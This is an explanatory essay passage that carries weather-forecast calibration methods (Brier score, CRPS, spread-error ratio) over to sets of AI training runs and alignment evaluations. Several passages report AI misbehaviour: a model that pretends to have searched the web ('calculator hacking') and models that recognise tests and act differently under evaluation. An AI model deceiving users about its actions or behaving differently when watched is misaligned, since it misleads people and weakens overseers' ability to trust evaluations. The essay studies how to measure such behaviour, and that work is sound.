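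- Ana says 30% every day and scores 0.21.
- Ben says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. He scores 0.12.
- Carla picks out the same days as Ben but says 100% and 5%. She scores 0.13.

Ana's forecasts are perfectly reliable, since it does rain on 30% of her days, but they can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score can separate this kind of weakness from poor reliability. Let $n_k$ be the number of days with stated probability $p_k$, $\bar o_k$ the share of those days on which the event happened, and $\bar o$ the share over all days. Then

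$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The last term is 0.21 for all three forecasters, because they face the same weather. Ben and Carla both have a resolution of 0.09, which measures how well they tell wet days from dry ones. Carla's score is worse than Ben's because her overconfidence adds 0.01.

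Small ensembles do badly on both checks even if every member is realistic. Suppose the true chance of rain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% each day, and each of three members independently has that day's chance of showing rain. When all three show rain, the forecast probability is 100%, but it rains on only 80% of those days. With 50 members, it would rain on 98% of the days when all of them show rain. The small ensemble therefore looks overconfident on a reliability diagram, although the only problem is the number of members.

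A *fair* Brier score corrects for this by subtracting $p_t(1-p_t)/(M-1)$ from each day's score. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair versions of its scores so that it can compare ensembles of different sizes.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to check, whichever score is used. A year of daily forecasts includes only about 18 days in the hottest 5%, and a reliability diagram divides the forecasts for those days into several groups by the probability they gave.

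### Grading the whole distribution

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, avoids having to choose an event. It is the Brier score for the event "the temperature is at most $z$", added up over every possible threshold $z$. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to this event, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 if the observation $y$ is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the integral equals

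$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation. The second is half the average distance between members, including each member's zero distance to itself. Without the second term, a forecaster would score best by putting every member at the median.

On day 1 of the example, the members were 10, 12 and 14 degrees and the observation was 15. The members' distances from the observation are 5, 3 and 1, which average 3. The three pairs of members are 2, 4 and 2 degrees apart, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 16. The CRPS is therefore $3 - 16/18$, or 2.11 degrees. A single forecast of 12 would score 3, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error.

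This formula penalizes small ensembles. When every member is an independent draw from the correct distribution, the average CRPS is $(M+1)/M$ times that of an infinite ensemble, so an ensemble of three scores a third worse and an ensemble of 50 scores 2% worse. The formula also gives small ensembles a better score if their members are too close together.

In 2008 Ferro and colleagues published an adjusted version that replaces $M^2$ by $M(M-1)$, leaving out each member's distance to itself:

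$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|$$

For day 1 this gives $3 - 16/12$, or 1.67 degrees. Ferro explained the general principle in 2014. A score is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true distribution. It is *fair* if an ensemble gets the best average score when its members are drawn from that distribution, however few members it has. The correction matters for other scores too, though its direction can differ. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), a score based on the logarithm of the forecast probability favours ensembles with too much spread if it is left uncorrected.

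*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out a flaw in the fair CRPS. If all members but one equal the observation, the score is a perfect 0 whatever the value of the remaining member. For example, members of 15, 15 and 40 score 0 when the observation is 15. This is mainly a problem for people who train a weather model to minimize the score, and some of them use an "almost fair" mixture of the two versions.

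Another weakness is that forecasters usually calculate the CRPS separately at each location and then average it, so an ensemble can score well with a good distribution of rain in every town but unrealistic patterns across the country. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, trained one version of a machine-learning weather model on the fair CRPS alone and another with an added term for spatial patterns. The first produced too much small-scale noise, and by day 5 its spread-error ratio was only 0.89 to 0.93, so it wasn't well calibrated even though it was trained on a score that favours calibrated ensembles.

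### Correcting forecasts with past errors

If an ensemble has been too cold or too narrow in the past, forecasters can correct the next forecast. A common method is *nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression*, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in the mid-2000s. It replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on those of the members:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a + b\,\bar x,\; c + d\,s^2\big)$$

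The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct the mean, while $c$ and $d$ correct the variance. Forecasters choose the values that would have given the best average CRPS on past forecasts. "Nonhomogeneous" means the variance can change from day to day, whereas ordinary regression uses the same variance for every forecast.

Suppose past forecasts give $a = 1$, $b = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1.5$. On day 1, the ensemble had a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, so the corrected forecast is 11.8 degrees with a variance of 7, or a standard deviation of 2.6. On day 2, it is 8.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.6. If $d$ were near 0, the ensemble's spread would not indicate which days were more uncertain.

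This method needs a long archive of forecasts and outcomes. Errors differ between places, seasons and forecast lengths, so each combination may need its own coefficients, and consecutive days add little information because their weather is similar. The archive must also come from the current model, since an upgrade changes the errors. Weather centres therefore produce *reforecasts* by running today's model from the analyses of past dates. Marzban and colleagues had reforecasts from a ten-member ensemble for every fifth day over 19 years, which gave 1,387 forecasts at each of 90 weather stations. Even 19 years includes only about two events of a kind that happens once a decade.

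Reforecasts usually have fewer members than live forecasts to save computing time, which can cause problems when forecasts are corrected. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) studies a correction that keeps the separate members but shifts their mean and stretches their distances from it. The corrected members are no longer independent, because each one depends on the mean of them all, so the fair CRPS is no longer fair. Roberts's formula shows that if a three-member ensemble is already perfect, choosing the stretch with the best fair CRPS can improve the score while making the forecasts less reliable, with a spread about 2.4 times too large. With nine members, the spread can be about 1.3 times too large.

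### How well calibrated ensembles are now

Machine-learning models can now produce ensembles with much less computing than physics-based models, and some are very well calibrated by the usual tests. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) describes a 51-member ensemble that took 2.7 days to train on one GPU. It makes forecasts in 12-hour steps, and random changes inside the network at each step give each member a different path. Its spread-error ratio averaged 0.99 in both test years, over seven weather variables and forecasts of 1 to 10 days. It also had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble for 96% of the 570 combinations of variable and forecast length in 2022.

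The spread was useful in at least one extreme case. In July 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. Five days earlier, the ensemble's forecasts for England and northern France ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 degrees above normal, and the actual temperature was 9.35 degrees above normal.

McGibbon and colleagues tested the main version of their model on 52 forecasts from 2020 with nine members each. From day 3 on, the spread-error ratio was within 4% of 1 for every variable, and the rank histograms were close to flat. But when they ran the same model for decades, its yearly averages were poorly calibrated, and the observed global temperature often fell outside the range of the members.

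Both models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and the tests also use ERA5 as the truth. The test years were separate from the training years, but any consistent errors in ERA5 would not show up in the scores.

### When the usual tests give the wrong diagnosis

*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, Environment and Climate Change Canada, December 2025) shows that an ensemble can pass both the spread-error test and the rank histogram while misrepresenting the uncertainty on most days. The tests can even indicate that the spread is too small when it is too large.

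Their argument looks at how forecasts at one location vary over many days. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance of one member's forecasts over those days and $\sigma_y^2$ the variance of the true weather. Let $C_{xx}$ be the covariance between two members and $C_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the truth. If $b$ is the average bias, the expected spread and error are

$$\mathrm{E}[s^2] = \sigma_x^2 - C_{xx}, \qquad \mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x - y)^2\big] = \frac{\mathrm{E}[s^2]}{M} + \sigma_y^2 + C_{xx} - 2C_{xy} + b^2$$

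Subtracting the second from $(M+1)/M$ times the first gives

$$\frac{M+1}{M}\mathrm{E}[s^2] - \mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x - y)^2\big] = (\sigma_x^2 - \sigma_y^2) - 2(C_{xx} - C_{xy}) - b^2$$

In a calibrated ensemble, the members vary as much as the real weather, any two members are as closely related to each other as each is to the truth, and the forecasts have no bias, so all three terms on the right are zero. But the spread-error test checks only the total of these terms, so errors in different terms can cancel.

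Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts of this kind. In one case there was no bias, $\sigma_x^2$ was 4, $\sigma_y^2$ was 1, $C_{xx}$ was 3.3 and $C_{xy}$ was 1.8. The first term is 3 and the second is −3, so the ensemble passed the spread-error test, and its rank histogram was flat. But the members exaggerated departures from normal weather. When the ensemble mean was 3 degrees above normal, the truth was on average only about 1.6 degrees above. A reliability diagram for unusually high temperatures revealed this exaggeration, because the ensemble predicted them far too often.

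The second case has the misleading diagnosis. The variances are still 4 and 1, but the correlation between two members is 0.9, and so is the correlation between a member and the truth. The table gives the spread and error for a large ensemble, along with what happens after each of two possible corrections:

| | Spread | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| After adding random noise to each member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
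| After halving each member's departure from normal | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The original ensemble's spread is smaller than its error and its rank histogram is U-shaped, so a forecaster would usually widen the ensemble. Adding noise makes the spread match the error and flattens the histogram, but the members' departures from normal are still too large. Halving every departure in the original ensemble instead corrects this and makes the forecasts fully calibrated. This halves the spread, which was already too small by the usual tests, but the error shrinks by even more.

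Wilks studied the same case in 2011 and concluded that the ensemble had too little spread. The spread was too small for the error of the uncorrected mean, but widening the ensemble is a poor remedy because it leaves that error three times larger than necessary.

The problem can occur in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member ensemble over two summer months. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the members varied much more than the real weather. Yet once they removed the average bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, even though the ensemble still predicted very high temperatures too often. The study covered only one season and one forecasting system, so we can't tell from it how common this is, but the same balance of errors appeared in other parts of North America.

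A ratio above 1 is safer to interpret. In all the unbiased cases Dirkson and Buehner examined where the spread was larger than the error, correcting the ensemble required less spread. To diagnose a ratio near or below 1, they recommend checking the three conditions separately, by comparing the average of the forecasts with that of the observations, then the variances, and then the correlation between members with the correlation between members and observations. Forecasters have to estimate these statistics from many past forecasts at each location and forecast length.

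## Using forecast tests on a set of training runs

Several runs of one training recipe are much like a weather ensemble. Each run is a member of the ensemble, but the runs differ in their random seeds, while weather forecasts start from slightly different states. If an evaluator measures how often each run breaks a rule, the ensemble mean is the average of those rates and the spread is their standard deviation.

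Forecasters test an ensemble against the weather that follows, but a set of training runs has no obvious equivalent to that weather. An evaluator could compare the runs with another run of the same recipe, a larger or later model, the model that the company deploys, or that model's behaviour once people use it.

### Another run of the same recipe

Suppose $M$ runs have rates $x_1, \dots, x_M$ with average $\bar x$, and the evaluator then trains one more run, with rate $x_{\text{new}}$. All the runs come from the same process, so they are *interchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their labels would change nothing we expect of them. They therefore share one expected rate and one variance $v$, and every pair has the same covariance $c$. If the runs are fully independent, $c$ is 0, but the argument also holds when $c$ is not 0.

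The sample variance $s^2$ equals the average of $\tfrac12(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all pairs of runs, so its expected value is $v - c$. The expected squared error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x - x_{\text{new}})^2\big] = \underbrace{\frac{v + (M-1)c}{M}}_{\text{variance of } \bar x} + \underbrace{v}_{\text{variance of } x_{\text{new}}} - \underbrace{2c}_{\text{twice their covariance}} = \frac{M+1}{M}(v - c) = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathrm{E}[s^2]$$

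The spread-error test checks this relation. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, derives it by assuming a perfect forecast, in which the members and the real weather are interchangeable. A weather ensemble meets that assumption only if it resembles the atmosphere, but runs of one recipe meet it by construction, for any model and any property, even if their rates fall into two groups.

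The earlier example of four runs with rates of 2%, 3%, 9% and 4% shows how empty the test is. Let each run take a turn as the outcome, with the other three as the ensemble:

| Held-out run | Mean of the other three | Variance of the other three | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.33 | 10.33 | 11.11 |
| 3% | 5.00 | 13.00 | 4.00 |
| 9% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 36.00 |
| 4% | 4.67 | 14.33 | 0.44 |
| Average | | 9.67 | 12.89 |

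The average squared error is exactly 4/3 of the average variance, so the spread-error ratio is 1. Any four numbers would give the same result, including 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The rank histogram is also perfectly flat, because each run has a different position among the four. The average fair CRPS is 1.83 points, which is half the average distance between two runs, so it measures how much the runs differ and contains no information about calibration.

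A new run can still show that the runs weren't interchangeable. If a company moves to new hardware and its new runs keep falling outside the range of the old ones, the move probably affected the results. Chang and colleagues made a similar check when they repeated a pretraining run twice on their own machines. On jailbreaks, the two reruns agreed with each other only slightly more than the first rerun agreed with the original (a difference in correlation of 0.011, with a 95% interval that includes zero).

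### The range for a fifth run

The spread can also help predict a new run. If rates follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next run is

$$\bar x \pm t\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{M}}$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new run's distance from the recipe's true mean, and the $1/M$ accounts for the error in estimating that mean. The multiplier $t$ is 3.18 for four runs, but would be 1.96 if the developer knew the true standard deviation. With a mean of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the range extends about 11 points on either side of the mean, from −6.6% to 15.6%.

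That is more than twice as wide as the 95% interval for the recipe's mean, which is 4.9 points either way. More runs would keep narrowing the interval for the mean, but if the standard deviation stayed at 3.1, the range for a new run would not fall below about 6 points either way. Fewer runs would make the range for a new run much wider, because they give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

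A rate of −6.6% is impossible, so the bell curve is a bad approximation here. Distributions of rates near zero usually have a longer tail on the high side. One remedy is to do the same calculation on the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert back, which gives a range of 0.4% to 30%. The upper end rises from 16% to 30% because the assumed shape of the distribution changed, and four runs are too few to check the new shape.

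The developer can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by using only the ranking of the runs. If the runs are interchangeable, a fifth is equally likely to take any of the five ranks. It therefore has a 20% chance of being worse than all of the first four runs and a 40% chance of falling outside their range of 2% to 9%. The developer would need 19 runs to reduce the chance that the next one is the worst so far to 5%.

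### A larger or later model

Developers often train small models to decide how to train a large one, so they may want to know whether the spread of rates across several small runs covers the large model's rate. This comparison can fail because the large model's rate comes from a different process than the small runs' rates.

Write the error of small run $m$, compared with what the large model does, as

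$$\varepsilon_m = b + \delta_m$$

where $b$ is the part of the error that every small run shares and $\delta_m$ is the part due to its seed. When we subtract one run's rate from another's, $b$ cancels, so the spread contains no trace of it. For example, suppose five small runs have an average rate of 6% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the large model's rate is 12%. If the large model were just another small run, the typical error would be 1.1 points. It is 6. Training more small runs would estimate the 6% more precisely but wouldn't bring it any closer to 12%.

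One such failure is also hard to interpret, because size may raise the rate by 6 points in general or this large run may have been unlucky. With results from many recipes, an evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by comparing averages, variances and correlations one at a time, as Dirkson and Buehner advise. If large models misbehave more than small ones by about the same amount every time, the evaluator should add that amount to the forecast and leave the spread unchanged. A later generation of models is harder to forecast, since its data, architecture and post-training usually change together, and errors from the previous generation may be a poor guide.

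### The model that the company deploys

When a company trains a full-sized recipe five times, it usually deploys the strongest model. If it chose at random, the deployed model would be interchangeable with the other runs. Suppose it picks the model with the highest coding score, and coding scores and cheating rates have a correlation of 0.6 across runs. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in coding, so the deployed model will cheat about 0.7 standard deviations more than a typical run. An ensemble mean that ignores this selection will underestimate the deployed model's cheating rate.

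The company also has little reason to forecast the deployed model's score on a test it can simply give the model. The other runs are more useful for checking whether that model is typical. If 19 reruns all misbehave less than the deployed model, either the model is unusual for its recipe or an event with a 5% chance has happened. Nobody can afford 19 reruns of the largest models, and if the company uses small models instead, differences due to size again get mixed up with differences between seeds.

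### Behaviour in deployment

A model's behaviour with real users is the closest equivalent of the weather, because it happens after the forecast and nobody knows it in advance. OpenAI has begun to forecast this behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's conversations with real users.

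Over three releases this gave 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because much of the correlation comes from some kinds of misbehaviour being far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66), but it had a smaller error than that assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

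The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

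They wouldn't have learned of the problem from a set of training runs. Each release had one known model, so any effect of its seed was already present in the model they tested. The uncertainty came from the difference between tests and real use. All the runs would have gone through the same flawed simulation, so this error is a large $b$, which the spread doesn't include. The spread between runs describes uncertainty about a model that nobody has trained yet, so it is the wrong error bar for a particular model in deployment.

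OpenAI could still use the errors in these 60 pairs to attach a range to each new forecast, such as "within a factor of three", as weather forecasters do, and then check how often the real rate falls inside it. This check wouldn't reveal the grader's own mistakes, because the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses a kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too.

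### Retrained networks that face a real outcome

Machine-learning researchers have long trained several networks with different seeds to estimate uncertainty. The best-known method is deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. By default, they trained five networks with different initial weights and data order. For numerical predictions, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance between their means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 3, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 3 + 4 = 7.

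Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had good reason to include a term for the networks' own variances. When they tried the simpler approach of training networks to give a single number and using only the disagreement between them, the estimates of uncertainty were worse on a small test problem. The standard deviation across training runs measures the same kind of disagreement.

Researchers score deep ensembles against correct answers from the world, so an ensemble can fail the test. Most alignment properties have no equivalent test. The correct response to a request for help with a poison may be to refuse, but scoring a set of runs against "refuse" measures how safe the runs are, not whether their spread is calibrated.

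Weather forecasters have used retrained networks as ensemble members too. For *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) trained 29 copies of a weather model from different random weights. When all 29 started from the same estimate of the atmosphere's starting state, their forecasts spread too little in the first days because they shared any error in that estimate. The spread-error ratio approached 1 only at longer lead times, when the starting state mattered less. The team got better results by perturbing the starting states as well.

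River forecasting offers an even closer parallel. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds to predict daily river flow at 269 sites in western Canada. They then compared the spread of the networks' predictions with their errors over ten later years. The errors were about twice as large as the spread at low flows, four times as large at high flows, and 18 times as large on days when a river rose above anything in its training record.

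Part of that gap comes from sources other than the seeds. Errors in the flow measurements and unpredictable variation in the rivers add to the error but not the spread, and choosing days by their observed flow can bias the comparison. But even with perfect measurements, the spread would be too small if all ten networks learned to underestimate floods in the same way. Gallant and Wilson split the errors into a shared part and a seed-driven part, like $b$ and $\delta_m$ above, and point out that disagreement between networks reflects only the seed-driven part. Multiplying every spread by the same number wouldn't fix the gap, because it grew with the flow.

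The spread was much better at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong. Discarding the 10% of days on which the networks disagreed most reduced the remaining error by 71%, compared with 86% for a perfect choice of days. Discarding the days with the highest predicted flow reduced it by 65%, so the spread helped in large part by picking out floods, which are hard to predict. Disagreement between runs might similarly help an evaluator choose which prompts to examine more closely, as long as they don't use the amount of disagreement as an estimate of the possible error.

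### Thousands of prompts can be a single case

A weather centre gets a new outcome every day, while an alignment evaluator gets one only when somebody trains a model. Testing the same model on more prompts does not add outcomes, though an evaluator with few training runs may be tempted to count each prompt as one.

Suppose an evaluator has four small runs and one large model, and records where the large model's rate ranks among the small runs' rates on each of 1,000 prompts. If the large model happens to be more cautious than all four small ones, it will have the lowest rate on most prompts, and the rank histogram will slope steeply. All 1,000 cases come from the same large model, so the slope is only one observation of how a large run compares with the small ones, and a second large run might produce the opposite slope.

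Forecasters have the same problem with neighbouring places, which have similar weather. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) averages each forecast's score over the whole map before estimating uncertainty, so 337 starting times count as 337 cases however many places the map contains. An evaluator can likewise average over prompts first, so that each outcome model contributes one number. Ignoring shared models can make results look much too precise. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which studies many pairs of language models, the intervals became two to three times wider once the analysis accounted for pairs that share a model.

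How many cases would be enough? If rates follow bell curves with similar spreads, the relative standard error of a spread-error ratio from $T$ independent cases is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{2T(M-1)}}$$

With four runs per ensemble, that is 16% for 25 cases and 8% for 100. So a calibrated set of runs with 25 recipes could easily have a measured ratio from about 0.7 to 1.4.

Correcting for bias with few cases makes the error look too small, a problem that *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) describes for weather forecasts. With five cases, subtracting the average error removes a fifth of the squared error even when there is no bias. The ratio then rises by about 12%, although the forecasts are no better.

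### Runs that share a base model

Repeating only the post-training is the cheapest way to get many runs, but their spread leaves out the variation between base models, so it is too small for predicting what a new pretraining run would produce. Early weather ensembles whose members shared one set of cloud formulas had a similar problem.

We can work out how much too small. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{base}}$ be the variance between base models and $\sigma^2_{\text{post}}$ the variance between post-training runs from one base model. The mean of $M$ copies contains the luck of one base model, and the new model contains the luck of another, so

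$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x - x_{\text{new}})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2_{\text{base}} + \frac{M+1}{M}\sigma^2_{\text{post}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2_{\text{post}}$$

In the jailbreak experiment, base models account for 32% of the variance in average non-refusal rates and post-training seeds account for 19%. These shares give an expected spread-error ratio of about 0.56 for two copies of one base model and 0.48 for a large number of copies. The typical error would be about twice the spread, and adding more copies would not fix this. Both shares are imprecise, so the true ratio could be quite different.

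The problem is much worse for predicting *which* jailbreaks work. If we put all profiles on the same scale, the correlations of 0.984 for a shared base model and 0.811 for different pretraining runs imply a ratio of only about 0.2.

Separate pretraining runs avoid this problem, but they still share their data and architecture. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models that were pretrained from different seeds, the models still made some of the same errors.

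### What researchers have tried so far

No published study seems to have applied the spread-error test, the rank histogram or the CRPS to alignment scores from a set of training runs. The closest work treats the CRPS itself as a score that varies between runs. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (*A Tale of Two Variances*, 2026) trained small networks to predict quantities such as the demand for rental bikes in Seoul. They scored each network's bell-curve forecasts with the CRPS, and repeated each experiment 50 times with a new random start and sample of training data.

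A single run was sometimes a very poor guide to the average. With one common method and 100 training examples from the bike data, the CRPS of a single run was within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. More data didn't always reduce the variance between runs. On a robotics dataset, the variance peaked at 500 examples, whether the experiment used 20, 30 or 50 repetitions. Changing the training objective largely removed the peaks.

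Zhan and colleagues also report that the variance at each training size predicts the error of a single run, with correlations above 0.96. This mostly follows from how they define that error. It is the typical distance from the 50-run average, divided by that average, so it has to be large where the variance is large. Their networks are also tiny, and part of the variation comes from the training sample rather than the seed. But the results suggest that a CRPS from one set of alignment runs and one outcome could be mostly luck.

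### A test that released data would allow

Chang and colleagues have released judge labels for every prompt and model in their experiment, which includes three base models for each of 25 data recipes. For each recipe, someone could therefore predict the third base model's average non-refusal rate from the other two without training any new models.

The obvious version of this test would be uninformative because the three base models are interchangeable. The spread-error ratio should therefore be 1 apart from chance, and it is exactly 1 if each base model is used as the outcome in turn. The same data can still be used to answer questions that interchangeability doesn't settle.

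One question is whether bell-curve ranges contain as many outcomes as they should. A range calculated from only two runs is too wide to test this, because $t$ is 12.7 and the range would typically extend more than 50 points either way. If all the recipes have similar spreads, an evaluator can instead estimate a shared standard deviation from the other 24 recipes. Chang and colleagues put the standard error of a single model at 3.44 points, which gives a range of about 8.5 points either way. If the ranges are right, about 24 of the 25 outcomes should fall inside them. Four or more misses would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so they would suggest that extreme runs are more common than the bell curve implies, or that some recipes vary more than others.

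Another question is whether disagreement between two runs warns that a third will be hard to predict. The evaluator could sort the recipes by the gap between the first two base models and check whether the third is harder to predict where the gap is large. If every recipe has the same true spread, the gap is due to chance and won't predict how hard the third is to predict. The gap between two runs is so noisy that 25 recipes would reveal only a strong relationship.

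The evaluator could also compare ways of making the forecast. The recipes' true averages seem to differ with a standard deviation of about 3 points, once we subtract the luck in the measured averages. Together with the 3.44 points for a single model, this implies the following typical errors:

| Forecast for the third base model | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Average of all the recipes | 4.6 points |
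| Average of the recipe's other two base models | 4.2 points |
| A blend, with 60% weight on the two base models | 3.9 points |

Two runs of the recipe would be barely more useful than knowing only that it is one of the 25. Forecasters make the same kind of correction as the blend when they pull an ensemble's mean towards normal weather. These calculations use summary figures and could be checked against the released labels.

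The most informative use of the data would be to use two post-trained copies of one base model to predict a model from another base model of the same recipe. The calculation above gives an expected ratio of 0.56, but the design does not guarantee it. A ratio near 1 would mean that repeating only the post-training is enough for average refusal rates, at least for models of this size and with this kind of post-training. The evaluator should count each of the 25 recipes as one case, because the many pairs within a recipe reuse the same three base models.

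Testing forecasts across model sizes would require training more models, because Chang and colleagues gave safety training to smaller models for only one data recipe. With small and large models for all 25 recipes, an evaluator could estimate the small models' average error from 24, correct for it, and test the correction on the remaining one.

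## Whether multi-run reporting should be standard

Training several models with the same recipe and publishing every result may be useful even where weather forecasters' tests don't apply. How useful this is depends on whether the claim is about the recipe or about one released model.

### What more runs buy

More runs give a more precise average for a recipe. From the single-model standard error in the experiment with 25 data recipes by Chang and colleagues, we can estimate how often a researcher who compares two recipes would rank them in the wrong order, if we assume bell curves and a true standard deviation of 3 points between recipes:

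| Runs per recipe | Standard error of a recipe's mean | Chance of ranking two recipes wrongly | A100-hours for both recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 points | 27% | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1.99 points | 19% | 90,000 |
| 5 | 1.54 points | 15% | 150,000 |
| 10 | 1.09 points | 11% | 300,000 |

The last column is based on the ten 7-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained, which took about 15,000 A100-hours each (an A100 is a type of GPU). The other columns come from models with 1 billion weights, so the table is only a rough guide to the trade-off. Going from one run to three removes nearly a third of the ranking errors. Most of the remaining errors involve recipes that are almost equal, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

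Some researchers publish improvements that are smaller than the differences between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied image classifiers and a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. They trained ten classifiers on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each one at 99.4% accuracy. At one size of change, the program could certify 54.3% of the test images on average, with a standard deviation between classifiers of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. Le and Cao then looked at 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness. The largest gains were between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

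The comparison is too harsh, because 28.9 points is the largest spread Le and Cao found, and the methods in those 11 papers may also make runs more alike. But without intervals, readers can't tell whether they do.

Training every recipe with three seeds wouldn't always be the best use of extra runs, though. Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 30 runs and wants the average non-refusal rate over all recipes of a certain kind. With the standard deviations used for the table, training ten recipes three times each gives a standard error of 1.14 points, while training 30 recipes once each gives 0.83. Similarly, using more base models and datasets gives better evidence for a claim about a method in general. With only one run per recipe, however, the researcher can't separate variation between recipes from variation between seeds, so they should repeat at least a few recipes.

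### Why one run might be enough for a release

Users interact with one checkpoint, and the company can test it directly at far less cost than training another. The average across runs of the same training recipe doesn't change how that checkpoint behaves.

For the largest models, the compute needed for more runs is also hard to justify. Reflection AI's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs used roughly 7 million GPU-hours for a single stage of training. Repeating that stage once would give only two runs, from which we could learn very little about the spread. A few extra runs can even make people overconfident, since three clean runs are still compatible with a recipe that produces bad models more than half the time.

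Additional training runs also add security work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests and risks of the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them and monitors all internal use of the model with tools. Every additional run of the recipe would produce another model that needs the same protection until the company deletes it.

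The main reply is that direct tests may miss something, partly because models can recognize tests. The AI company Anthropic has an investigator examine its models' internal activity during simulated audits. In 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

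Other runs of the recipe could help here. Write $q$ again for the share of bad runs and $d$ for the chance that the tests catch one. If the released model has passed, the probability that it is bad anyway is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-dq}$$

Suppose the released model passed tests that catch half of bad runs, and the company tests ten other runs of the same recipe. If three of them fail, the best estimate is that 60% of runs are bad, and the formula gives a 43% chance that the released model is bad. If only one fails, the best estimate is that 20% of runs are bad, and the chance that the released model is bad drops to 11%, even though its own test results are the same.

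This works only if it is a matter of chance which bad runs the tests catch. If every run recognizes the same tests, every run will pass and the company will learn nothing. The company also needs an estimate of $d$, which it could get by deliberately training bad models and counting how many its tests catch.

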